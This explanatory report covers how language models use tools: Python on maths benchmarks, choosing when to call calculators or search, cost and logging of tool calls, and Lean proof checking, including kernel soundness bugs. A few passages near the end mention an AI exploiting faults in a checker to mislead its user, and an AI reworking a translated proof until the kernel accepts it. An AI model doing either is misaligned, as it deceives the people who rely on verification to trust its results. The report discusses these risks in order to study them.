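The model found the equation by reasoning and left the search to Python, so it used the interpreter as more than a calculator. The program looks for a change of sign between two endpoints, so it would miss both solutions if the curve crossed zero twice between them. That never happens for this equation, but the program doesn't check. The pairs can also be counted without a search, because a polygon exists exactly when one of the two numbers is at most 5 and the other is at least 7, which gives 2 × 5 × 94 = 940 pairs.

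The trained model usually reasoned in words for about 4,000 tokens before it ran any code. Lin and Xu added a reward for running code earlier, but training became unstable. Their method scores each answer relative to other answers to the same problem. When all the answers were correct, only the timing of the code affected their relative scores, so the method penalised about half of them. Lin and Xu solved this with a small bonus that could never outweigh correctness. The model then first ran code after about 1,000 tokens, and ran it 3.3 times per problem instead of 1.3. Its accuracy on AIME 2025 stayed about the same.

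### Competition scores with and without code

In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner comparison by testing the same trained models with and without Python. The models, TRICE-4B and TRICE-30B, have about 4 and 30 billion parameters.

| Test | 4B, text only | 4B, Python | 30B, text only | 30B, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 79.2% | 96.7% | 89.2% | 99.2% |
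| HMMT 2025 | 71.3% | 86.7% | 81.7% | 92.5% |
| BeyondAIME | 58.5% | 71.3% | 71.0% | 82.5% |
| IMOAnswerBench | 61.0% | 68.9% | 72.3% | 80.3% |
| APEX 2025 | 5.6% | 13.9% | 0.0% | 16.7% |

Python improved every score. On the first two tests, the small model with Python beat the large one without it, and on BeyondAIME they tied. The models' answers were also shorter with Python, as expected from the argument about tokens. The training was designed to teach tool use, so some of the gap between scores with and without Python could come from the models learning to depend on it. The small model's text-only score on AIME 2025 hints at this, since it fell from 82.5% before training. But dependence is unlikely to explain much of the gap, because most of the other text-only scores held steady or rose.

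Access to Python isn't enough by itself. Before this training, the 30-billion-parameter model almost never used Python when Cheng and colleagues offered it on BeyondAIME, yet its score fell from 66.0% to 58.0%. A hint can bring out some of the missing ability. *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026) reports using hints to make a smaller Qwen3 model write code. Before any training, 36% of the training problems were solved at least once with code but never in words. Some of these successes may come from having more attempts.

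The strongest models now solve most of the problems in much harder tests. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the FrontierMath benchmark, lets models run Python while they reason and has them submit each answer as a Python function. In this set-up, Claude Fable 5 solved 88% of the hardest tier, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% in early 2026. Both models could use Python, so most of the rise presumably comes from better reasoning and better programs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 97.6% for the company's own newer model but doesn't state whether the model could run code.

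Python is also less useful when the task is to prove something. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems without tools, writing its proofs in ordinary language. A proof has to cover every case, and a program that checks ten million of them may still miss some. A proof checker is the tool that helps with this task.

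### Failed calls and wrong answers

When a program crashes, the interpreter returns an error message and the model can try again. *PRUNETIR* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) counted these failures while Qwen3-8B worked on AIME 2024. Attempts that ended in a correct answer averaged 2.0 failed calls, compared with 14.6 for those that ended in a wrong one. The medians were 1 and 4, so a minority of very long runs accounts for much of the difference. The model usually fixed an error within a few turns or not at all, and at least one run in twenty made 50 calls.

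Hard problems could explain this pattern, since they lead to both more crashes and more wrong answers. But Zhang and colleagues also changed how errors were handled, without retraining the model. Once the model had fixed an error, their software deleted the failed attempts from its context. If the error persisted for two more turns, the software returned to the point before the failed call and had the model try again. After two such restarts in a row, it prompted the model to continue without the tool for a while.

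Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 62.1% to 72.7%, and the average number of tool calls fell from 7.7 to 4.2. Of the 10.6-point gain, 2.4 points came from deleting old errors, 5.1 from restarting and 3.1 from pausing the tool. The problems were the same in each case, so failed calls seem to cause some of the wrong answers. On the harder BeyondAIME, the gain was only 4.4 points. A developer who adopts this method should keep a separate log of the deleted calls, because an investigator may need them even if deleting them improves the model's accuracy.

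The method reacts only to error messages, so it can't catch errors that don't produce one. Cheng and colleagues describe a case in which a Qwen3 model had to count arrangements by averaging over 32 symmetries. Its reasoning in words led to 2420/32 = 75.625, which can't be right, because the number of arrangements must be whole. The model then wrote a program that contained the same mistaken assumptions and used Python's whole-number division, which drops the fraction. The program printed 75, and the model gave that as its answer instead of the correct 88.

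Python worked as designed, but this removed the only visible sign of the mistake. A check that the total was divisible by 32 would have stopped the program with an error message, but a person or the model would have had to identify that requirement and write it into the code.

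## Choosing whether to call a tool, and which one

Toolformer called its calculator on nearly every word problem, while one of the models that Cheng and colleagues tested almost never ran Python when given the option. Whether either behavior is right depends on which questions the model could have answered alone and on whether the tool makes its answers better or worse.

### When a call helps

Wu, Das and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, had models answer each question once without a tool and once with a forced tool call. They scored both answers from 0 to 1. A model needs help with a question if its score without the tool, s<sub>alone</sub>, falls below a threshold. The benefit of a call is the difference it makes:

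Δ = s<sub>tool</sub> − s<sub>alone</sub>.

No score exceeds 1, so Δ is at most 1 − s<sub>alone</sub>, and a model that already answers perfectly cannot gain from a call. A model that scores poorly alone may also gain nothing, because a search can return nothing useful or the model can pass the wrong numbers to the tool. A developer who can pay for only K calls should use them on the K questions with the largest positive Δ.

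Wu and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and six open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. Three tasks used web search and three used a calculator. In a further run, each model decided for itself when to call. These are the results for products of two to eight numbers, such as 635 × 270 × 229 × 850 × 13:

| Model | Right alone | Right with forced calls | Products a call would fix | Products the model called on | Right when it decided |
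|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 100% | 1% | 66% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90% | 100% | 10% | 61% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 78% | 100% | 22% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 42% | 100% | 58% | 97% | 100% |
| Gemma3-27B-IT | 42% | 100% | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral3.1-24B-IT | 31% | 29% | 12% | 11% | 29% |
| Llama3.2-3B-IT | 17% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 called the calculator on 66% of the products, although a call could improve only 1% of its answers. Because nobody knows in advance which answers those are, calling too often is a sensible policy when the tool is exact and takes little compute. A developer writing a safety case might prefer a system that calls the tool every time, because it is predictable.

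Mistral called the calculator about as often as it should have, but mostly on the wrong multiplication problems, and did slightly worse than with no calculator. The number of calls is therefore a poor measure of whether a model chooses well. Llama called the calculator every time and got every problem wrong, including 166 that it had solved alone. On another task, squaring large numbers, a call would have corrected 656 of Mistral's 1,000 answers. Mistral missed 305 of those calls and made 204 that didn't help.

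The third calculator task used Gao and colleagues' word problems with large numbers. Forcing the models to call the calculator lowered the scores of six of the seven, and Mistral's fell from 52% to 28%. Only GPT-5.5 improved, from 72% to 75%. This fits AI21's finding that the hard part is working out the right calculation from a text.

All these figures depend on a limit of 512 tokens per answer. The models Mohsenvand tested could write thousands of tokens and multiplied 20-digit numbers without error. With that many tokens, the stronger models would probably need the calculator less often.

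### Searches that make an answer worse

Web search is a harder case than a calculator because its results can be irrelevant. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-120B to describe 500 people, places and things taken from real ChatGPT conversations, and sorted its answers into three bands by the share of correct claims. With one search engine, searching would have moved 173 answers into a higher band. The model searched in only 79 of those cases, and it also searched in 65 of the 327 cases where searching would not have done so.

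One of the 500 was "Sky Blue". Without a search, the model described the colour, and every claim in its answer was correct. When it searched, it got pages about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues. It wrote about football instead, and only 58% of its claims were correct. The scoring favours the first answer, since it is hard to be wrong about a colour being calming, but the second answer contained real mistakes.

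Wu and colleagues also told the models what each search cost and how many they could still afford. Most models searched less as the price rose but still went over budget. A limit like this belongs in ordinary code, as does the single gate in front of the two payment tools.

### Predicting need from hidden states

To fix this, Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier for each open model. The classifier reads the model's hidden state at the end of the question, much as OccamLLM's switch does, and predicts whether the model needs a tool. If so, the software calls the tool.

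The results are mixed. On the word problems, Gemma's calls fell from 94% of questions to 29%, and its score rose from 56% to 59%. GPT-OSS-120B improved from 72% to 76% at describing people and things by searching more than twice as often, but it dropped from 57% to 50% on questions from real users. On the products, the classifier reduced calculator calls from 61% to 4%, but the score fell from 100% to 91%, which is a large loss of accuracy for the calls saved.

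The classifier is more useful when calls are scarce. When calls were allowed on at most 40% of the products, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 82% with the classifier's choices and 66% with its own. Its own choices were an easy baseline to beat, because the software granted the model's requests in order until the calls ran out. The benefit of a call was harder to predict than the need for one, because it depends on what the tool will return. Giving the classifier a description of the tool did not consistently help.

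### Tools on easy questions

In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) studied unnecessary tool calls by 16 models on GSM8K word problems. They counted a question as easy for a model if the model answered it correctly in at least four of eight attempts without tools. The models averaged about 0.9 calls per easy question, hardly fewer than per hard question. With tools available, the average score of six frontier models fell from 93.2% to 86.4% on easy questions and rose from 16.4% to 46.0% on hard ones.

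Part of this pattern would appear even if the tools had no effect, because the eight attempts used to sort the questions also served as the baseline. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time. It has a 64% chance of getting at least four of the eight attempts right, in which case the question counts as easy and the baseline averages 61%. Eight new attempts with a tool that had no effect would average 50%, so the tool would seem to have lowered accuracy. Luck can't explain the largest drops, such as Llama 3.2 3B's from 88.6% to 39.4%, and it doesn't explain the number of calls.

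One cause of unnecessary and missed tool calls, according to Zeng and colleagues, is that models misjudge which questions they can answer without tools. They had models answer each question 1,024 times without tools. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on questions it had answered correctly in more than 90% of those attempts, yet it often made no call on questions it had nearly always got wrong. Another cause is training that rewards only a correct final answer and so doesn't penalize unnecessary calls. When Zeng and colleagues also rewarded making fewer calls, a 7-billion-parameter model made 66.7% fewer and a 32-billion-parameter model made 60.7% fewer, with no loss of accuracy.

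Such training saves money, but it can make answers harder to check. When the model multiplies numbers itself, the calculation has no specification and the log has no calculator entry. Under Wu and colleagues' definition, a call has no benefit if the model would have been right without it, but the call may be quite useful to someone who has to confirm the answer.

### Preferring tools that people can inspect

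Zhang, Donnelly and colleagues (2025), in *It’s LIT! Reliability-Optimized LLMs with Inspectable Tools*, put a number on this. They give each tool a cost with three parts: how unreliable its results are across different inputs, how hard it is to debug, and how complex its arguments are. These are some of their scores:

| Tool | Unreliable results | Hard to debug | Complex arguments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
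| Calculator | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Database loader | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| ARIMA, a standard forecasting method | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| BERT, an older neural network for text | 2 | 10 | 8 | 20 |
| The language model itself | 1 | 15 | 14 | 30 |

The cost of a Python program is the square root of its number of lines, multiplied by the number of packages it imports if there is more than one. For example, a 16-line program that imports two packages has a cost of 8.

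The prompt lists the scores, gives five worked examples, and instructs the model to propose two to four plans, add up the scores for each and carry out the one with the lowest total, without sacrificing accuracy. In one test, the model had to predict what share of patent applications the US patent office would accept in each of the first four months of 2013, given the figures for 2009 to 2012. Without the scores, it loaded the data (3), computed the monthly rates with a short program (2.2) and ran an ARIMA forecast (8), for a total of 13.2. With the scores, it loaded the data (3) and averaged the past figures for each of the four months (3), for a total of 6.

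Both forecasts were poor. But anyone who reads the second program can see that it ignores eight months of each year, whereas the fault in the ARIMA forecast could lie in the data or the settings.

### What happened to accuracy

Zhang and colleagues tested five models from 2023 and 2024 on 13 types of question about patents and AI research papers. Inspection cost was similar or lower in 61 of the 65 combinations of model and question type, and accuracy was similar or higher in 48. They conclude that the gains generally come without a loss of accuracy.

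The averages by difficulty are less reassuring. On easy questions, such as counting applications in a database, four of the five models became more accurate, with GPT-4 Turbo going from 81% to 90%. The plans for these questions were already low-cost, and the examples in the prompt may have helped as much as the scores. Cost usually fell furthest on the medium questions, which both simple and complex tools can handle. GPT-4 Turbo's cost on them fell from 25.1 to 13.5. Accuracy on the medium questions also fell for all five models, though mostly by only one to four points. On the hardest questions, three of the models kept relying on the language model, at a cost of about 30 with or without the new prompt.

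Lower scores also don't prove that the answers became easier to check, because the evaluation measured success with the same scores the models were prompted to minimise. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with examples but didn't time people looking for errors.

### Who sets the scores

The researchers chose the scores themselves and invite users to substitute their own, but they report results for only one set. One surprising value is the language model's 1 for unreliable results, which is better than logistic regression's 3. The model's total of 30 comes almost entirely from the other two parts, so the scores mainly measure how easy a tool is to inspect.

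Moderate changes to the weights wouldn't alter most choices. Suppose a hospital cares more about reliable results and multiplies that part of the score by w. If lower scores are better, logistic regression scores 3w + 4 and the language model w + 29, so the language model is the better choice only if w is above 12.5.

The choice of tool is more sensitive to the exact scores when they are close. A one-line program without packages scores 1 and the calculator scores 2, so a model that picks the lower score should send 6574 × 9132 to Python. The score doesn't account for privileges, although an interpreter may have access to files or the network. A program also scores lower if it packs the same steps into fewer lines, which can make it harder to read.

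The language model proposes the plans, adds up their costs and chooses one, and it can make mistakes in all three tasks. Ordinary code could do the last two. It could also reject any plan that uses the language model for a step the calculator can perform.

### The price of a calculator call

Besides inspection, the choice of whether to call a tool affects token costs. Suppose a user asks for 6,574 × 9,132 in a 20-token question. Assume that the calculator's description takes 100 tokens, the call 40, the result 20 and the final answer 20, that writing out the long multiplication takes 150, and that a token the model writes costs five times as much as one it reads.

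A call needs two passes through the model. In the first, the model reads the description and the question, 120 tokens, and writes the call. In the second, it reads all of that again with the call and the result, 180 tokens, and writes the answer. In units of one token read, the costs are:

| Method | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer, no tools | 20 | 20 | 120 |
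| Long multiplication in text | 20 | 170 | 870 |
| Calculator as the only tool | 300 | 60 | 600 |
| Calculator as one of 50 tools | 10,100 | 60 | 10,400 |

Answering immediately uses the fewest tokens, but Wittmann's tests show that such answers can be unreliable. Whether the calculator uses fewer tokens than written working depends on the length of the tool descriptions. If they take D tokens in total, the call uses 2D + 400 tokens, which is less than the 870 for written working only when D is below 235. The calculator compares better when the numbers are longer. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes 100 single-digit multiplications instead of 16, so the working might be six times as long, while the call grows by only a few tokens.

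The last row shows why large collections of tools are expensive. Tool descriptions and earlier results can take up more than 50,000 tokens before the model reads a request, according to Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*. Two of the remedies in Anthropic's *Manage tool context* deal with descriptions. Caching lowers the price of reading the same descriptions repeatedly, and a search tool keeps them out of the context until the model looks for them, which adds a turn.

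### Several calls in one program

Tool results also fill the context. With direct calls, each result enters the conversation, and the model processes it again on every later pass. A model can instead write one program that makes many calls. *ProgAgent* (2026) explains that the program keeps intermediate results in variables and prints only what the model needs.

In an example from Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, this approach reduces a task from 150,000 tokens to 2,000, partly because the model loads only the descriptions it needs. Savings in controlled tests are smaller. Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, compared direct calls with programs on simulated office work:

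| Tasks and model | Tokens per task, direct | Tokens per task, program | Price per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software company, Claude Opus 4.8 | 945,000 | 406,000 | $1.20 → $0.64 | 44.9% → 52.9% |
| Software company, GPT-5.5 | 465,000 | 242,000 | $0.66 → $0.54 | 45.3% → 45.1% |
| Banking, consulting and law, Claude Opus 4.8 | 397,000 | 337,000 | $0.73 → $0.61 | 41.1% → 40.1% |
| Banking, consulting and law, GPT-5.5 | 328,000 | 256,000 | $0.52 → $0.48 | 39.8% → 37.8% |

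Programs saved between 15% and 57% of the tokens. GPT-5.5's costs fell by much less than its token counts because most of the tokens it saved were cached, and cached tokens are cheap. An unrestricted command shell did better still. With it, Opus scored 69.4% on the software company's tasks and used 264,000 tokens. But a shell can run any code, so Mak and colleagues recommend it only where a company can isolate it. Where policy requires a list of approved tools, they recommend programs limited to those tools.

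Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) found in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* that programs used more tokens than direct calls when there were fewer than about 26 independent calls, because programs need long instructions. At 48 calls, programs used 3,535 tokens and direct calls used 5,097. The tools in these tests only repeated their arguments, so the comparison leaves out the tokens that programs save when tools return long results.

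Programs also change which errors can occur. Suppose an agent converts 20 invoices into euros and adds them up. With direct calls, the model has to copy each amount and exchange rate into the next call, and could miscopy any of them. A program passes the values in variables, which prevents these copying errors. But if one exchange rate comes back as 11.0 instead of 1.10, the model can't catch the error because the program returns only the total.

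An investigator who reads the conversation has the same problem, because it shows only the program and its printed output, not a record of each call the program made. *I-PTC* (2026) reports tests in which GPT-5.4's programs made an average of 83 calls per task. Even the tool-call counts that Mak and colleagues publish leave out calls made inside programs.

Developers can save tokens without losing the arguments and results of each tool call, because the software that runs the calls can store them in a log outside the model's context. As with direct calls, developers may have to turn this logging on.

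The investigator needs the program as well as the log. One of Patel and colleagues' tasks was to find the circumference of a circle of radius 7 and use it as the side of a square. The model's program called the circumference tool, but the tool returned only the radius, so the program had to calculate 2π × 7 ≈ 43.98 itself and pass that to the tool for the square. With real tools, a program could do this unnecessarily, as GPT-4o did when it added 6573 and 1 before the `add` function had run. The log would show two successful calls in the right order, and only the program would show that the second didn't use the result of the first.

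## Proofs accepted because Lean has checked them

A proof checker takes the reasoning itself as input and rejects it if any step breaks the rules, whereas a Python program's output doesn't show that the reasoning behind it was wrong when it prints 75 instead of 88. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a computer-checkable proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. It has 17 million lines, far too many for anyone to read, but *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the next day that it is correct.

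### A statement, a proof and a kernel

Lean is a language in which people and AI models write mathematical statements and proofs for a computer to check. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, counts nearly 300,000 theorems in its standard library, Mathlib. Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, gives a very short example:

```lean
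theorem demo_honest : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The name `demo_honest` has no effect on the mathematics. The statement stands between the colon and the `:=`, and the proof comes after it. Here the proof is `rfl`, short for reflexivity, the rule that anything equals itself. To apply the rule, Lean has to confirm that 2 + 2 and 4 are the same number once it has unfolded the definitions. It builds whole numbers from 0 and an operation "next", so 1 is next(0) and 2 is next(1). Addition has two rules, a + 0 = a and a + next(b) = next(a + b). Therefore

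2 + 2 = next(2 + 1) = next(next(2 + 0)) = next(next(2)) = 4.

The two sides match, so Lean accepts the proof. If the statement were 2 + 2 = 5, the two sides would differ by one "next" and Lean would report an error.

A proof can also cover infinitely many cases. The fast multiplication program in the example of proof-carrying code relied on a shortcut, which Lean can prove for all integers:

```lean
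theorem shortcut (a b c d : ℤ) :
    (a + b) * (c + d) - a * c - b * d = a * d + b * c := by ring
```

With 65, 74, 91 and 32, both sides equal 8,814. The word `ring` calls a program that expands brackets and rearranges terms. The program produces a proof object, a complete record of which rule justifies each step, and passes it to Lean's kernel, the small program that checks it. Nobody has to trust `ring`, because the kernel would reject a faulty proof object. The same applies to a language model that writes a proof. Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe this design in their MIT lecture notes, *Lean*, as "a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proof terms".

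A model that calls Lean passes it a statement and a proof. If the proof is wrong, Lean returns an error message. A mistake in the statement can still produce no error, because Lean checks whether the proof establishes the statement, not whether the statement is the intended theorem.

### Checking 17 million lines

In ordinary notation, the statement that Alpöge's proof establishes is:

If ζ(s) = 0, s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

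Here s is any complex number and ζ is the Riemann zeta function. Mathematicians leave ζ undefined at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the condition s ≠ 1 excludes the value Mathlib assigns there. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) gave a formal statement of the hypothesis 16 months before the proof appeared, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted the statement to make the proof easier.

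To certify the proof, the communities used four questions from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. The first is whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intend, and experts had already vetted Mathlib's version. The second is whether the code compiles, which dozens of people confirmed. The third is whether the code proves that statement and not a similar one. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file, and two independent programs found that it matched the theorem proved. The last is whether the proof is valid, and several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. The checkers used an exported copy containing only data, so malicious code hidden in the original files couldn't interfere.

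Other mathematicians published their own checks. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that the kernel accepted every one. A second checker, nanoda, found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the results depend. The release also includes a proof of the generalized hypothesis for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. Rubinstein ran the checks with Claude Code, made by the company whose model found the proof, but he published the scripts so that anyone can rerun them.

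On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. It proves exactly the same statements, so mathematicians didn't have to review again what the statements meant. Rubinstein ran it through six kernels in five hours, and all six accepted it. Langley (2026) observes in *We have proof automation now* that once a statement is correct, in theory only the existence of a proof matters, not its contents.

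The proof's contents matter to anyone who wants to know why the Riemann hypothesis is true. By 22 November, Rubinstein had written a 265-page draft guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems, but the guide reduced the hypothesis to 13 simpler claims that it didn't prove. Mathematicians therefore knew that the hypothesis was true before they could follow the argument in ordinary language. This is often acceptable in a safety case, since a hospital needs to know that its dosing program is correct but may not care whether the proof explains why.

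### Computing an answer and certifying one

Unlike a calculator, which computes an answer, Lean certifies one that came from somewhere else. In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, Sarma and Hay (2017) make a similar distinction between two older kinds of mathematical software. Computer algebra systems manipulate formulas to answer specific questions, such as what the derivative of an expression is. Theorem provers establish that a mathematical object or a program has a certain property. The paper surveys known weaknesses in the design of computer algebra systems and recommends connecting them to theorem provers.

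Connecting a computer algebra system to Lean could catch invalid simplifications. SymPy, an algebra system that models often use through Python, simplifies x/x to 1, which is wrong when x is 0. When asked to solve x²/x = 0, it simplifies the left side to x and returns x = 0, where the original expression has no value. In Lean, the theorem that x/x = 1 requires a proof that x isn't 0, so the same shortcut would produce an error. An algebra system could still propose the simplification, and Lean could then check it.

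As with proof-carrying code, checking can take much less work than finding. Finding the factors of 8,051 by trial division means trying 22 primes that fail before reaching 83, while checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. A proof object has the same advantage because all the choices have been made and the checker only has to follow them. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that a checker called con-leche went through the whole exported proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds, using 64 processor threads. That is about 7,500 definitions and theorems a second. Nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 threads.

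According to Hales, people spent about 20 work-years writing a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. For software, Langley cites the seL4 team's finding that the proofs for its operating system core took about ten times as long as design and implementation. AI has reduced the work of writing proofs more than the work of checking them. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem whose 13 million lines had taken 11 days to generate.

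Checking sometimes takes a lot of computing power, though. When Anthropic asked a mathematician who writes for Xena to examine the Fermat proof, his computer ran out of memory, and he needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to compile it. Some proofs also make the checker do long calculations. Five files in the Riemann proof exceeded the default limit of one checker, lean4lean, and passed only after Sutherland raised it. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) warns that the current way of running external checkers won't scale to libraries of a billion lines, which some Lean users already propose to build.

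### When the statement is wrong

Xena gives an example of a formal statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean compiles it without errors. But 0 is a natural number in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

Mistakes like this one tend to be found, because nobody can prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If the formal version covered only positive numbers and exponents divisible by 4, Lean would accept a proof based on Fermat's own argument from the 17th century, and the hard part of the theorem would remain unproved. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might not notice.

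OpenAI's October 2026 release included Lean code for about 290 theorems. In around 38 cases, according to Xena, the code doesn't state the main theorem of the paper, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

Statements can also be long. Axiom, an AI company, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of a large area of algebra. To be sure what it proves, a mathematician would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post's author hadn't met anyone who had checked them carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, since a theorem this intricate would probably fail if one were wrong. This is reasonable evidence, but weaker than the kernel's check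 of the proof.

Even a definition from Mathlib can be unsuitable. Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations*, part of a collection of formal conjectures, deliberately omits one extension of the hypothesis. Mathlib defines the function involved by an infinite sum and sets it to 0 wherever the sum doesn't converge in the required way. The formal function therefore has many zeros that the actual function lacks, which would make the conjecture trivially false.

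When an AI translates a written proof into Lean, it can change the argument until the kernel accepts it, so a successful check doesn't show that the written proof was right. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found such a mismatch in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The mismatch doesn't make the Lean theorem false, but it matters to anyone who wants to reuse a step from the written proof. Alpöge avoided this problem by releasing the proof in Lean from the start. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen also prove that, in general, resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a task no program can always do. Their theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often translation fails in practice.

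### Extra axioms and faults in the checker

An axiom is an assumption that Lean accepts without proof. Anyone can add one, even a false one such as 2 + 2 = 5, and the kernel will then accept a one-line proof that 2 + 2 = 5 because it follows from the axiom. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on and shows whether its proof relies on `sorry`, a placeholder that marks a gap. The Riemann theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The first treats statements that imply each other as equal, the second allows a proof to choose an element from any collection that has one, and the third lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as identical.

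Faults in the kernel are harder to detect, and the consequences can be severe. If a bug lets through one contradiction, any statement can be proved. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted. The conjecture predicts that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel dropped part of certain nested definitions before checking it, so a meaningless term could pass. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later.

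Nanoda, a checker written separately in another programming language, had also accepted the false proof. Kumar's copy was a week old and contained an unrelated bug that Nanoda's developer had just fixed. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) takes this as evidence against relying on second checkers. He compares it to towing a spare car that breaks down along with the first, and says he knows of no case in which a second checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

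Paulson's objection was fair when he published it on 30 July, but newer evidence is more favourable to second checkers. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found several more bugs in the kernel using an AI specialised in cybersecurity, and de Moura reported two days after Paulson's post that Nanoda had caught all of them. This doesn't show that two checkers fail independently. The Collatz proof combined a bug in each, and an attacker who can search for such combinations needn't wait for both to fail by chance.

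Errors can also come from the software around the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a bug in a low-level function that extracts part of a piece of text. Ilunga's team exploited it to make Lean display a nonsensical proof of Fermat's theorem as checked. The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, which Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof, so a successful compilation alone would have been weaker evidence than it seemed. Nanoda doesn't run on Lean's own software, and Sutherland built con-leche with a later version of Lean that had the fix.

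Con-leche is also a response to the kernel bugs. It comes with a proof, checked by the official kernel, that it can never accept a contradiction, provided that set theory is consistent. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) dates the start of work on the idea to 30 July. Claude wrote both the checker and its proof under close human supervision. This breaks Tegmark and Omohundro's rule that an AI must not write the checker, and Claude is from the same model family as the AI that found the Riemann proof. The risk is smaller than this suggests, because people wrote the kernel that checked the proof about con-leche, and nanoda gave the same result on the Riemann hypothesis.

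The proof covers con-leche's code but not the compiler that turns it into a running program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, as a checker called con-ron, and proved that con-ron follows the same algorithm. De Moura thinks the Lean and Rust compilers are very unlikely to share a bug. He lists Lean's software for arithmetic on large whole numbers, which proof checking partly depends on, among the remaining risks.

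A checker can fail safely by giving no verdict. The copies of con-leche and con-ron that shipped with Lean gave none on the Riemann proof because they didn't support one kind of definition in it, so Sutherland had to build a newer con-leche. A computer algebra system usually offers less protection because it returns an answer without a proof object, and a second program has to redo the work instead of checking the steps. Sarma and Hay warned that a more capable AI might exploit faults in such a tool to mislead the person using it. Breitner has not seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

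### Amazon's checks on ordinary language

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a service that tries to check ordinary chatbot answers against a company's rules by translating both into logic. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains the process. A customer uploads a document, such as a leave policy, and a language model extracts variables and formal rules from it. The customer reviews and tests the result. When a chatbot later answers an employee's question, a language model translates the question and answer into the same variables, and logical reasoning software determines whether the answer agrees with the rules. *VERAFI* (2025) describes the method behind the service as a translation into SMT-LIB, a standard input format for such software.

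Suppose a company gives parental leave to full-time employees who have worked there for more than a year. The formal rule might be

eligible ⇔ full-time ∧ months of service > 12,

where ⇔ means "exactly when" and ∧ means "and". An employee writes, "I've been here full time for a year. Can I take parental leave?", and the chatbot says yes. If the model translates "a year" as 12 months, the software finds a contradiction, because 12 is not more than 12. If it translates the phrase as 13 months, or if the original rule came out as ≥ 12, the software approves the answer. Its logic is correct in each case, and only the translation differs.

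AWS advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" when it released the service widely, in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), and repeated the figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). "Up to" means the figure is a best case, and a customer with vague or complicated rules may get lower accuracy.

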